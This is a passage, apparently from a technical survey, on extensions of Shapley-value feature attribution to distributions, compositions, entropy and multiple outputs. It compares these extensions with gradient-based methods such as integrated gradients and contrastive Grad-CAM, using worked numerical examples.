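Mohammadi and colleagues define the payoff of S as the sum of all terms that involve only features in S. The stochastic Shapley value then splits each term equally among its features:

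φ_i = Σ_{T containing i} f_T(x_T) / |T|.

Suppose the postcode alone adds 20,000 to a house price, the survey alone adds 10,000, and their interaction subtracts 6,000. The Shapley value splits the interaction equally, so the postcode receives 17,000 and the survey 7,000. In a Gaussian process the three terms are random, so both attributions are random too.

The sum still has 2ⁿ⁻¹ terms for each feature, but the model's structure provides a shortcut. The kernel, the function that determines the covariances, builds each interaction by multiplying one-feature kernels, and it gives all interactions of the same size the same scale. For three one-feature kernels a, b and c, the sum over pairs is

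ab + ac + bc = ½[(a + b + c)² − (a² + b² + c²)],

so the program can compute it without listing the pairs. Newton's identities extend this to larger groups, and Mohammadi and colleagues use similar recursions to compute both the means and the variances of the attributions. A second algorithm of theirs explains the variance of the model's predictions across inputs, which gives a global measure of each feature's importance.

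The speedup applies only to this family of models, and fitting a Gaussian process to a large training set still takes a lot of computation. The payoff matches GP-SHAP's if the features are independent, because any term that involves an absent feature then averages to zero. If the features are correlated, a known feature also carries information about the absent ones. GP-SHAP's conditional average includes this information but the sum of terms leaves it out, so the exact algorithm may give different attributions from GP-SHAP even if neither has sampling error.

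### Shapley compositions

Noé and colleagues explain multiclass predictions without using sampled outcomes. They treat the class probabilities as a composition, which is a list of positive parts, such as the amounts of each mineral in a rock, where only the ratios matter. In the geometry that John Aitchison developed for such data, adding two compositions means multiplying them class by class and rescaling the result to sum to one, and subtracting means dividing and rescaling in the same way.

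In the three-class example, the prediction moves from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). Dividing the new probabilities by the old ones gives (0.4, 1, 2.5), and rescaling these to sum to 1 gives a difference of about (0.10, 0.26, 0.64). A feature with no effect has a difference of (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The entry for class 3 is 2.5 times the entry for class 2 because the feature multiplies the ratio of class 3's probability to class 2's by 2.5. The value 0.64 is not the probability of class 3 or of any transition.

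The Shapley composition averages these differences over coalitions with the usual Shapley weights, using Aitchison's addition in place of ordinary addition. Noé and colleagues prove that it is the only attribution that satisfies linearity, symmetry and efficiency in this geometry. Adding the features' compositions to the base prediction one at a time gives the model's actual prediction, and every intermediate result is a probability distribution.

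A Shapley composition is the softmax of a feature's ordinary Shapley values for the logarithms of the class probabilities, because taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition. A network's logits give the same result, provided the payoff averages logits over any replacement values. Logits differ from log-probabilities by an amount that is the same for every class, and softmax removes it. A user who already has a Shapley value for each logit can compute the composition with almost no extra computation. Unlike the logit values, the composition assigns no effect to a feature that raises every logit equally.

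For up to four classes, Noé and colleagues draw each composition as an arrow in a space of one fewer dimensions. With three classes, the two coordinates are

(1/√2) ln(p₁/p₂) and √(2/3) ln(√(p₁p₂)/p₃).

The arrow's length measures how strongly a feature contributes, and its direction shows which classes the feature favours. In the three-class example, the change has coordinates of about −0.65 and −1.12 and a length of 1.30.

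Noé and colleagues applied the method to an Iris flower that a support vector machine classified as versicolor with probability 0.83. The arrow for petal width was the longest, at 1.27, followed by petal length at 1.02, sepal width at 0.36 and sepal length at 0.28. The two petal arrows pointed in almost the same direction (cosine similarity 0.99), so both features shifted the prediction in much the same way. This would be harder to see in three bar charts, one for each species. With ten digit classes, they have to plot two or three dimensions at a time or use histograms. They describe their experiments as proofs of concept. Their estimation algorithm assumes that features are independent.

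How often a feature with a given composition changes the outcome depends on the starting probabilities. Multiplying (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) by the same factors of 0.4, 1 and 2.5 and rescaling gives about (0.918, 0.023, 0.059). The composition and the length of its arrow are the same as before, but with Gumbel noise the probability of change ι falls from 0.369 to 0.062. Distributional values are therefore suited to questions about how often outcomes change. Compositions describe relative evidence, since adding one works like a Bayesian update that multiplies the odds between classes by the same factors whatever the starting probabilities.

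The direction of an arrow can mislead for a similar reason. Its component in the direction of a class compares that class with the geometric mean of the other two, so the class's probability can change even when the component is zero. In the Iris example, the petal-length arrow has almost no component in the virginica direction. Noé and colleagues infer that petal length has little influence on virginica's probability, but the small component doesn't establish this. For example, the factors 0.4, 1 and 2.5 have no component in the direction of class 2. Multiplying the probabilities (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) by them and renormalizing gives about (0.478, 0.149, 0.373), so the probability of class 2 rises by nearly half because class 1 loses so much.

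Effects can also still cancel. If a feature produces the three-class change when it is added first and reverses it when it is added second, its composition is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and its arrow has length zero, while ι is 0.369. The method cannot handle the XOR game because compositions cannot contain zero probabilities. With probabilities of 0.01 and 0.99 instead of 0 and 1, both features would again appear to have no effect.

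Noé and colleagues themselves compare their approach with distributional values. Their approach needs no additional random process, but it cannot give the probability that a feature flips the predicted class. Transition probabilities for three or more classes depend on the choice of coupling, so avoiding that choice is an advantage when ratios are enough.

### What the Shapley axioms imply about several outputs

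Computing separate Shapley values for each output ignores how the outputs are related, but *Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction* (Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues, 2026) proves that the classical axioms allow no other method. If each coalition's payoff is a list of m numbers, and the attributions must satisfy efficiency, symmetry, the null player axiom and linearity for these lists, then each feature's attribution for an output must equal the standard Shapley value computed from that output alone.

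Shapley's original proof extends to games with m outputs if its simple games give one unit of a single output k to any coalition that contains the whole group T. Each member of T then gets 1/|T| of output k and zero of every other output, and linearity extends this result to all games with m outputs. No step allows an attribution to move from one output to another.

Biccari and colleagues describe the theorem as conditional. A method that combines outputs has to give up at least one axiom or apply the axioms to something other than the original outputs. Anyone who finds separate Shapley values an incomplete explanation of a predicted distribution therefore cannot find a better rule under the same axioms. The theorem doesn't establish that the separate values are complete.

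Shapley compositions are consistent with the theorem because they satisfy the axioms for log-ratios instead of probabilities, and each coordinate in the space of arrows is an ordinary Shapley value. Distributional values avoid the restriction by giving each feature a random variable instead of a list of m numbers. Their means are the separate Shapley values for each class, as the theorem requires. The additional information, such as the probability of a transition from class 1 to class 3, comes from the coupling and does not satisfy the same efficiency axiom.

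### Entropy games

Watson and colleagues use an approach also known as InfoSHAP to explain how features change the uncertainty of a prediction. In their motivating example, the outcome Y is Gaussian with mean X and variance Z², where X and Z are independent features. When the payoff is the expected value of Y, X receives the entire attribution, even though Z determines how wide a prediction interval should be.

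Entropy is a payoff that gives Z credit. For a binary prediction, measured in bits, it is

H(π) = −π log₂ π − (1 − π) log₂(1 − π),

which is 0 when the outcome is certain and 1 when both outcomes are equally likely. The four predictions in the two-feature example have entropies of 0.722, 0.881, 0.971 and 1. Feature 1 adds 0.159 bits when it arrives first and 0.029 when it arrives second, so its Shapley value is 0.094. Feature 2 adds 0.249 bits when first and 0.119 when second, for a value of 0.184. Together they account for the total increase of 0.278 bits.

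Feature 2 therefore adds more uncertainty than feature 1, even though its Shapley value for the probability is 0. It raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.4 or lowers it from 0.7 to 0.5. These changes cancel in the Shapley value, but both increase the entropy because they bring the prediction closer to an even chance.

Watson and colleagues also consider a payoff that measures how close a coalition's prediction is to the full prediction. This payoff is the negative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average number of extra bits needed to encode outcomes from the full prediction using a code designed for the coalition's prediction. In the binary example, feature 1 receives 0.113 bits and feature 2 receives 0.209, which add up to the divergence of 0.322 bits between the full prediction and the prediction with no features. Feature 2 again ranks first because it brings the prediction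 closer to its final value in both orders.

A feature's entropy contributions can also cancel, when it makes some coalitions' predictions more certain and others less certain. In the XOR game, every prediction is certain, so every entropy is zero and both features receive zero. Entropy is the natural payoff for deciding which measurement would make a prediction more certain, but not for explaining why a model predicted one class over another.

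When absent features take their values from many inputs, the payoff depends on whether we average before or after computing the entropy. Suppose an unknown feature makes the predicted probability either 0.1 or 0.9, with equal chances. If we average the predictions first, the probability is 0.5 and the entropy is 1 bit. If we average the entropies of the two predictions, the result is 0.469 bits. The first payoff includes the uncertainty about the missing feature, and its attributions add up to the difference between the entropy given all the features and the entropy given none. The attributions from the second add up to the difference between the entropy at this input and the average entropy across inputs. With a single baseline, as in the two-feature example, the two payoffs are identical.

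The same arithmetic separates uncertainty about the model from randomness in the data. If two members of an ensemble predict 0.1 and 0.9, their average prediction has an entropy of 1 bit, of which 0.469 bits are the average entropy of the members' predictions and 0.531 bits come from their disagreement. Watson and colleagues use this decomposition to let users attribute each part to the features separately. A distributional value cannot separate the two parts if the program averages the ensemble's probabilities before applying the threshold rule.

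### Uncertainty shared between several outputs

A weather model may predict the temperatures at noon and 1 p.m. together. A feature can leave the uncertainty of each temperature unchanged and still affect how closely they move together. Separate entropy games give such a feature zero for both outputs. *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* addresses this by defining games at three levels:

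- The marginal game uses the entropy of each output separately.
- The sequential game uses the entropy of each output given the outputs before it.
- The joint game uses the entropy of all the outputs together.

The joint entropy is the sum of the sequential entropies, by the chain rule for entropy. Shapley values are linear, so each feature's joint value is also the sum of its sequential values. If the outputs are independent given the features, the marginal and sequential values are the same.

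Suppose both temperatures have Gaussian distributions with fixed variances, and a feature raises their correlation from 0 to 0.8 in every coalition. The feature's marginal values are both zero. The joint entropy falls by −½ log₂(1 − 0.8²), or 0.74 bits, so the feature's joint value is −0.74. In the sequential game, the feature's value is zero for the noon temperature and −0.74 for the 1 p.m. temperature, because knowing the first now helps predict the second.

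The sequential attributions depend on the order of the outputs. A forecast's outputs are naturally ordered by time, but outputs such as a person's height and weight have no natural order, and reversing them would move the −0.74 bits from one output to the other. The sum of the marginal values minus the joint value doesn't depend on the order. It is the Shapley value of the total correlation, the amount by which the outputs' separate entropies exceed their joint entropy. In the example it is +0.74 bits.

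All three levels average the entropies of complete predictions, so the model only has to provide its usual output for a complete input. A positive value means the feature makes this prediction more uncertain than the average prediction. The entropies have exact formulas for Gaussian outputs, and the paper provides estimators for models that return only samples. Its examples include Chronos-T5, a general-purpose forecasting model that can predict a new time series without further training.

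Biccari and colleagues showed that separate attributions cannot detect changes in dependence, so these games have to account for dependence in the payoff. The joint game does this while keeping all the Shapley axioms, but it again gives each feature a single number.

### Variation in the attributions themselves

Two other methods also attach distributions to Shapley values, but what varies is the attribution, not the outcome. Ketenci, Urteaga and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Shapley Network*, train a neural network to produce a prediction together with its explanation. For each feature, it returns a Gaussian distribution with mean μ_j(x) and variance σ_j²(x). In the basic version, the predicted outcome is a constant plus the sum of these random attributions and some remaining noise. Its variance is therefore

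σ_total² = σ_0² + Σ_j σ_j²(x).

A term in the training objective pulls each μ_j towards the Shapley value of the network's own average prediction. Without it, the network could divide the prediction among the features in many other ways and still fit the data equally well. After training, a single pass through the network gives the means and variances.

This kind of probabilistic Shapley inference is fast, but it requires training a new model, so it cannot explain an existing classifier. The variances add up because the model treats the attributions as independent given the input, whereas GP-SHAP calculates the covariances between them. The shares σ_j² also cannot be negative, so a building survey that makes a price prediction more precise gets no credit for reducing the variance.

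Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RoSHAP*, study how much feature rankings change when a user trains the model again. They draw bootstrap samples, which are random samples of the training data with replacement, and fit a new model to each one. They then compute SHAP values on the examples left out of that sample and add up their absolute values for each feature. The score for feature j combines the results of all the runs:

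RoSHAP_j = (1 − P_0j) m_j² / s_j.

P_0j is the proportion of runs in which the feature's total is zero, m_j is the median of the non-zero totals, and s_j is the standard deviation of the totals. A feature scores highly if the models use it often and its attributions are large and consistent.

Xiang and colleagues tested the score on 600 simulated examples with 1,000 features, only ten of which were informative. With 1,000 bootstrap runs, eight of the ten ranked in the top 12. With only ten runs, eight still ranked in the top 12, but the lowest-ranked informative feature fell from 85th to 317th. A standard SHAP analysis of one fitted model gave the most informative feature a score of zero. This shows that a single model can be an unreliable guide to which features matter in the data. The SHAP values may still have been correct for that model, since it may not have used the feature.

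To justify using few runs, Xiang and colleagues prove that each feature's total approaches a Gaussian distribution as the number of examples grows. The proof assumes that attributions for different examples are independent, which is a strong assumption because one fitted model produces many of them. A feature that the model doesn't use, for instance, gets zero for every example. In the simulation, the totals were roughly Gaussian for two of the three plotted features and slightly skewed for the third.

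A user could easily combine this approach with distributional values by refitting the classifier on bootstrap samples and computing ι for each fitted model. Each ι would measure how often a feature changes the outcome of one model, and the spread of ι across models would show how much this frequency depends on the training data.

### The methods side by side

The costs below are for n features. "Ordinary sampling" means one model run per feature for each random order of arrival.

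| Method | Object explained | Source of randomness | Additivity | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributional value | Change in the sampled outcome | Outcome noise and random coalition | Holds for each value of the noise after averaging over coalitions | Ordinary sampling, plus a table of transitions at each step for multiclass predictions |
| Stochastic Shapley value with GP-SHAP | Average contribution to an uncertain function | Posterior distribution of functions | Holds for every draw | 2ⁿ payoffs and their covariances, or a sample of coalitions |
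| Stochastic Shapley value for a FANOVA Gaussian process | Average contribution to a sum of separate effects | Posterior distribution of functions | Holds for every draw | Quadratic in n |
| Separate Shapley values | Each output on its own | None | Holds for each output | Ordinary sampling, with all outputs from the same runs |
| Shapley composition | Ratios between class probabilities | None | Holds for log-ratios | Ordinary sampling |
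| Entropy games | Uncertainty of one or more outputs | None in the attribution | Contributions sum to a difference in entropy | Ordinary sampling if the entropy has a formula, otherwise extra samples of the output |
| Probabilistic Shapley inference | Predicted mean and variance | Learned Gaussian distribution for each attribution | Means and variances both add up, with a constant and a noise term | Training a special network, then one pass per prediction |
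| RoSHAP | Ranking of features across refitted models | Bootstrap samples of the training data | None for the final score | One model fit and one SHAP analysis per bootstrap run |

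## Comparison with gradient-based attribution

Shapley-style methods switch whole features on and off, which can take hundreds of thousands of model runs for a single image. For neural networks, gradients take less computation. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes them during training, can also compute how fast one output changes with each input feature, all in a single backward pass. Gradient methods turn these rates into attributions. Most of them explain a single number, as standard Shapley values do, but for small changes they are simply related to transition probabilities.

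### From plain gradients to integrated gradients

The plain gradient of an output f for feature i is the rate of change ∂f/∂x_i at the input x. If it is 0.2, raising the feature by 0.01 raises the output by about 0.002. Gradient times input multiplies this rate by the feature's value, x_i ∂f/∂x_i, which estimates the effect of raising the feature from zero to its current value, assuming the rate stays constant. The rate is constant in a linear model, and *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* (2019) proves that gradient times input then equals the exact Shapley value for a baseline of zero.

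In a neural network the rate can fall to zero before the input is reached. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example

f(x) = 1 − max(1 − x, 0),

which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so both methods give the feature no credit, even though it has raised the output from 0 to 1. This problem is known as saturation.

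Their solution, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline x′ to the input:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα.

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average is 1/2, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1.

The attributions of all features add up to f(x) − f(x′). Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness, and it corresponds to Shapley's efficiency axiom. It holds exactly for the integral, but a program has to approximate it with a finite number of points. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that any shortfall in the total then equals the numerical integration error. For example, if f(x) = x² between 0 and 1, ten equal steps with the gradient taken at the start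 of each give a total of 0.9 instead of 1. The paper's method avoids this error, but only for graph neural networks with a special polynomial design.

Noisy gradients along the line are a separate problem, which more steps do not necessarily solve. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) proposes weighting the gradient contributions with a softmax of the squared gradients. The entropy in the title is that of the weights, and the method does not explain the entropy of a prediction.

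### The Aumann–Shapley value

Integrated gradients are the Shapley values of a game with infinitely many tiny players. Suppose we divide each feature's change from the baseline into a thousand equal steps, treat every step as a player, and let the players arrive in random order. When 30% of them have arrived, so have about 30% of each feature's steps, and the current input is close to the point 30% of the way along the straight line from the baseline to the original input. The next step changes the output by roughly the gradient for its feature times the step size. As the steps shrink, the total change from a feature's steps approaches its integrated gradient. Economists call this limit the Aumann–Shapley value and use it to divide the cost of a joint project among its participants.

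The two values agree for a product of features with a zero baseline. If f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, each feature receives 1/2 at the input (1, 1), because the gradient for each feature rises steadily from 0 to 1 along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1).

Integrated gradients and Shapley values can also differ sharply. For f = min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), Sundararajan and colleagues show that integrated gradients give all the credit to feature 1, because x₁ is smaller than x₂ along the line from baseline to input and so only x₁ affects the output. The standard Shapley value gives each feature 1/2, because the output stays at zero until both features have changed from their baseline values to their input values. Sundararajan and colleagues regard the choice between these answers as somewhat subjective. They also argued that integrated gradients are the only single-path method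 that treats symmetric features alike, but *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) reports criticism of the original proof.

Positive and negative effects can still cancel in integrated gradients. One smooth version of the XOR game is f = x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂. On the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the gradient for each feature falls from +1 to −1, so both integrated gradients are zero, like the Shapley values. The plain gradient at (1, 1) is −1 for both features, the same as the leave-one-out score. Neither gradient method shows that each feature can change the outcome in either direction.

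### Scores, probabilities and log-probabilities

A classifier has several outputs to differentiate, and the choice affects the explanation. The probability of class c is p_c = e^{θ_c}/Z, where θ_c is its score and Z = Σ_k e^{θ_k}. Taking logarithms gives ln p_c = θ_c − ln Z. When the scores change slightly, ln Z changes by Σ_k p_k dθ_k, the average change in score weighted by the class probabilities. Therefore

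d ln p_c = dθ_c − Σ_k p_k dθ_k and dp_c = p_c (dθ_c − Σ_k p_k dθ_k).

Suppose the prediction is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and a small change in one feature changes the scores by (−0.1, 0, 0.1). The average change in score is −0.03, which gives:

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in score | −0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Change in log-probability | −0.07 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Change in probability | −0.035 | 0.009 | 0.026 |

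An explanation of class 2's score gives the feature zero, yet the feature makes class 2 more likely.

At a single input, the gradients of the probability and the log-probability rank features in the same order because they differ only by a factor of p_c, the class probability. Their integrated gradients can rank features differently because p_c changes along the line from the baseline to the input. Integrating the log-probability's gradient gives more weight to effects that occur where the class is unlikely.

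*Why Not Other Classes?* (Wang and Wang, 2022) points out that researchers often confuse explanations of a classifier's probabilities with explanations of its scores. Integrated gradients were designed for probabilities, but PyTorch classifiers usually return scores without a softmax, and users commonly apply the method to those scores.

### Transition probabilities for a small change

The softmax derivative gives the net change in each class's probability. Distributional values divide this change into flips between classes. The calculation below uses the formula for the joint table to find this division when the change is small. It is not a published result.

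Number the classes so that dθ₁ ≥ dθ₂ ≥ … ≥ dθ_d. In the formula

c_k = (w_k − w_{k+1}) / (D_k D_{k+1}),

the numerator is then approximately dθ_k − dθ_{k+1}, and both factors in the denominator approach Z. When we add up the c_k from r to s − 1, the intermediate terms cancel and leave (dθ_r − dθ_s)/Z². Multiplying by e^{θ_r} and e^{θ_s} gives the probability of a flip from s to r:

p_r p_s (dθ_r − dθ_s) if this is positive, and 0 otherwise.

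In the example, the probability of a flip is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.020 from class 1 to class 3, 0.015 from class 1 to class 2, and 0.006 from class 2 to class 3. Class 1 therefore loses 0.035, class 2 gains 0.015 − 0.006 = 0.009, and class 3 gains 0.026. These are the changes in probability from the table above, and they match for any small change, because

Σ_s p_c p_s (dθ_c − dθ_s) = p_c (dθ_c − Σ_s p_s dθ_s) = dp_c.

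The gradient of a class's probability is thus the rate of flips into the class minus the rate of flips out of it. For class 2, the gradient is small because the two rates partly cancel.

For these score changes, the exact formula gives 0.0209, 0.0144 and 0.0062, so the approximation is within 5%. It is much worse for the larger change from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.2, 0.3, 0.5):

| | Class 1 to 3 | Class 1 to 2 | Class 2 to 3 | Net change in class 2 |
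|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small-change formula | 0.183 | 0.137 | 0.055 | +0.082 |
| Exact formula | 0.231 | 0.069 | 0.069 | 0 |

Integrating the small flips, as integrated gradients do with small changes in output, gives the correct net changes but not the correct transition probabilities. If the scores move in a straight line to their final values, the accumulated flips are 0.201 from class 1 to class 3, 0.099 from class 1 to class 2, and 0.099 from class 2 to class 3. These add up to 0.399, but the probability that the outcome changes is 0.369. The total is higher because about 3% of outcomes move from class 1 to class 2 and later to class 3. Integration counts both moves, while a transition probability compares only the first and last outcomes.

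A user can compute a table of small-change flips for every feature from the network's gradients for all d scores, which take d backward passes. The table depends on the choice of coupling, here Gumbel noise, but the gradients of the probabilities do not. For the small change above, inverse-CDF sampling in the order 1, 2, 3 would instead move 0.035 from class 1 to class 2 and 0.026 from class 2 to class 3, with no flips from class 1 to class 3.

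### Class-contrastive gradients

Explanations of two similar classes often highlight the same pixels. A bird's body, for example, is evidence for many species. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) found this overlap with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes an output back through the network using modified gradient rules. For an image with a zebra and an elephant, LRP highlighted both animals whichever class it was explaining. The paper's contrastive version highlighted only the animal that belonged to the class. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) uses gradients to explain why a network predicted class P rather than class Q.

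Wang and Wang compare the target class t with all its rivals at once. For feature i, their weighted contrast is

∂θ_t/∂x_i − Σ_{s≠t} α_s ∂θ_s/∂x_i, where α_s = p_s/(1 − p_t).

The weights α_s are the probabilities of the alternatives to the target, rescaled to sum to one. The weighted contrast multiplied by p_t(1 − p_t) is the gradient of the target's probability. Computing the contrast therefore takes only one backward pass, starting from the target's probability instead of its score.

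Franceschi and colleagues say contrastive methods of this kind are linked to theirs, and the small-change formula makes the link precise. The weighted contrast is proportional to the net rate of flips into class t from all the other classes. If class 3 is the target in the example, the weights are 0.625 for class 1 and 0.375 for class 2. The weighted contrast is 0.1625, and multiplying it by 0.2 × 0.8 gives the net gain of 0.026. But the weighted contrast does not show that 0.020 of this gain came from class 1. To explain one pair of classes, a user can differentiate θ_t − θ_s, because the derivative is proportional to the net rate of flips between them.

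Wang and Wang argue that the equivalence also holds for integrated gradients, because integrated gradients with a zero baseline equal gradient times input in networks that have no constant terms and use only ReLU units (which replace negative numbers with zero). That result applies to the scores. For a probability, the weights α_s change along the line from the baseline to the input. They start out equal, because every score is zero at the baseline, and end at the values above. With three or more classes, integrating the gradient of the probability therefore generally gives a different explanation from the weighted contrast at the input.

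In their main test, Wang and Wang used Grad-CAM, which weights the feature maps in a network's last convolutional layer by their average gradients to produce a coarse heatmap. They kept only the regions with positive or negative attributions for a class, blurred the rest of the image, and measured the class's share of the combined probability of the top two classes. On CUB-200, a dataset of 200 bird species, the second most likely class had an average share of 0.290 before blurring. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the test with their own code:

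| Second class's share after blurring | Wang and Wang | Eriksson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Positive regions kept, ordinary Grad-CAM | 0.406 | 0.461 |
| Positive regions kept, weighted contrast | 0.776 | 0.759 |
| Negative regions kept, ordinary Grad-CAM | 0.418 | 0.402 |
| Negative regions kept, weighted contrast | 0.137 | 0.199 |

With ordinary Grad-CAM, keeping only the regions that supposedly count against the second class raises that class's share from about 0.29 to 0.40 or more, when it should lower it. The weighted version moves the share in the right direction both times, and Wang and Wang found the same advantage on four other datasets, covering aircraft, food, flowers and cars. The test favours their method, because it measures relative probabilities, while ordinary Grad-CAM explains a score.

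The bias is stronger in another of their tests, which shifts every pixel slightly according to the sign of its attribution. When the change per pixel is limited to a small amount, following the sign of a quantity's gradient increases that quantity fastest. Eriksson and colleagues confirmed that shifting pixels by the gradient of the score raised the score, while shifting them by the weighted contrast raised the probability and the accuracy. This shows that the two explanations measure different things, but not that one is more faithful than the other.

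Eriksson and colleagues also found that the original experiment had used a pixel limit of 0.003, not the 0.001 stated in the paper, and that the update equation was wrong. They could not reproduce the look of the heatmaps, and theirs had much larger negative areas. They successfully extended the method to another version of Grad-CAM, but a modified version of FullGrad, another heatmap method, gave entirely negative maps that were contrastive only after normalisation.

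### Gradients of variance and entropy

A gradient method can also explain uncertainty if we differentiate a measure of uncertainty instead of a class score. *Sensitivity Analysis for Predictive Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2017) does this separately for randomness in the outcome and for uncertainty about the model. A feature with a large effect on uncertainty about the model may need monitoring, because even a small change in its value can move the input into a region where the model has little data.

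Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects* that a first-order method is poorly suited to explaining the variance of an ensemble's predictions. Variance is an average of squared differences, so it depends on pairs of features as well as single ones. Their method explains each network's prediction separately, then takes the covariance of the explanations across networks.

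For example, suppose one network attributes 30,000 of a house price to the postcode and 10,000 to the building survey, while another attributes 10,000 and 20,000. In thousands, the predictions are 40 and 30, with a variance of 25. The attributions vary as follows:

| | Postcode | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Postcode | 100 | −50 |
| Survey | −50 | 25 |

The four entries add up to the variance of 25. The networks' attributions vary most for the postcode, but the variation for the survey partly offsets this. To get one number per feature, Bley and colleagues either keep only the diagonal entries, 100 and 25, or add up each column, which gives 50 and −25. The diagonal entries cannot be negative, so they never show a feature reducing uncertainty.

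The methods were compared on seven regression datasets by removing features in order of importance and measuring how quickly the ensemble's variance fell. The score is the area under the curve of variance as features are removed, so lower is better. Scores were averaged over the 100 most uncertain test examples in each dataset. The comparison covered ensembles of ten separately trained networks and Monte Carlo dropout, which makes ten predictions from one network while randomly switching off some of its units.

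| Method | Ensemble | Monte Carlo dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance of LRP, diagonal | 0.269 | 0.354 |
| Covariance of gradient times input, diagonal | 0.291 | 0.371 |
| LRP | 0.288 | 0.398 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.303 | 0.438 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.333 | 0.422 |
| Gradient times input | 0.338 | 0.432 |
| Covariance of gradient times input, column sums | 0.343 | 0.434 |
| Plain gradient | 0.482 | 0.510 |

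The plain gradient is clearly the worst method. The covariance method's advantage comes from dropping the interactions, which Bley and colleagues suggest become unreliable as the test removes more features. In ReLU networks without constant terms, the column sums are exactly half of gradient times input applied to the variance, so the two methods rank features identically, which is why their scores are nearly equal. The diagonal LRP version was best on average, but sampled Shapley values beat it on one ensemble, scoring 0.357 against 0.375.

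A second experiment used a known cause of uncertainty. Bley and colleagues trained five networks to classify faces as male or female without any pictures of people wearing glasses. For test images with glasses, the explanations identified the glasses as a main source of uncertainty. The glasses' contribution fell sharply after further training on the pictures that had been left out.

For a single classifier, we can differentiate the entropy H = −Σ_c p_c ln p_c instead. Its change is

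dH = −Σ_c ln p_c dp_c,

which is +0.028 in the three-class example, so the feature makes the prediction slightly more uncertain. If all three classes have probability 1/3, however, the entropy is at its maximum and its gradient is zero for every feature. The same score changes still flip 4.4% of outcomes.

Comparisons of uncertainty explanations have not yet shown any one method to be clearly best. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (Schiller, 2026) evaluates combinations of uncertainty and attribution methods on tabular and image data with eight metrics. Gradient-based methods consistently outperformed perturbation-based ones on consistency and conveyance, but different methods agreed little with each other. Schiller concludes that no single metric is enough to judge an uncertainty explanation.

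### Choosing between gradients and distributional values

Gradient methods require a differentiable model and access to its internals. A random forest's output is constant between thresholds, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Distributional values require only the model's predictions, so they also work with models behind a web interface. For text, gradient methods differentiate with respect to the numerical vectors that represent the words, whereas distributional values can be computed by adding or removing whole words.

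Gradient-based attribution takes far less computation when gradients are available. Sundararajan and colleagues say integrated gradients take 20 to 300 model calls, whereas a Shapley sampler needs 10,000 calls for one order of arrival if each pixel of a 100 × 100 image is a feature. Sundararajan and colleagues also suspect that a mixture of real and baseline pixels may look unlike anything in the training data and distort the attributions. Integrated gradients avoid such mixtures, but with a black baseline they evaluate the model on darkened copies of the image, which may also be unlike the training data.

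| | Gradient of a class probability | Integrated gradients | Distributional values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Gradients | Gradients | Predictions |
| Cost | One forward and one backward pass | 20 to 300 calls | One call per feature for each sampled order |
| Size of change | Very small, at the input | From baseline to input, all features together | From baseline to real value, one feature at a time |
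| Saturation | Can miss important features | Captures changes along the line | Captures changes between coalitions |
| Interactions | Only the effect with all other features present | Averaged, so effects can cancel | Opposite effects stay separate |
| Contrast between two classes | Net direction, from the score difference | Net change, from the score difference | Probability of each flip, given a coupling |

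Saturation is a particular problem for confident predictions. When p_t = 0.999, the factor p_t(1 − p_t) is about 0.001, so the gradient of the probability is tiny even if removing a feature would completely change the prediction. Within one image, the same factor shrinks every feature's gradient, so their ranking doesn't change, but comparing the sizes of attributions across images becomes misleading.

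A distributional value can show that a feature's effect reverses direction, but not which other feature causes the reversal. Integrated Hessians, described in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), attributes effects to pairs of features by integrating second derivatives, which measure how one feature's gradient changes with another feature.

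Franceschi and colleagues cite Wang and Wang's method but don't test it. Their removal tests compare distributional values only with standard Shapley values, and neither Eriksson and colleagues' reproduction nor Bley and colleagues' benchmark includes distributional values. These experiments therefore don't show whether distributional values, which need more model runs, are better than gradients at identifying the features that separate two classes. A direct test would naturally compare them with the integrated gradient of θ_t − θ_s, using the same baseline, because that gradient is already contrastive and needs at most a few hundred model calls.

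## Controlled comparisons on small models and in pixel-removal tests

Franceschi and colleagues compare distributional values numerically with standard Shapley values in two ways. On the Iris flower dataset, they count how often the two methods rank features differently. On images, they remove pixels in the order given by each method and track how the prediction changes.

### Feature rankings on Iris

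The Iris classifier computes a score for each species as a weighted sum of the four measurements plus a constant, then applies softmax. For every flower in the training set, Franceschi and colleagues ranked the features by their summed absolute Shapley values and again by the probability of change ι. The two rankings differed for about 80% of the flowers, and the most important feature differed for about a third of those, or roughly 27% of all flowers.

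Two rankings count as different if any features swap places, even the two least important. Four features can be ranked in 24 ways, so two unrelated rankings would differ 96% of the time and disagree about the top feature 75% of the time. The comparison shows that the choice of score matters, but it can't show which ranking is better, because nobody knows the correct one.

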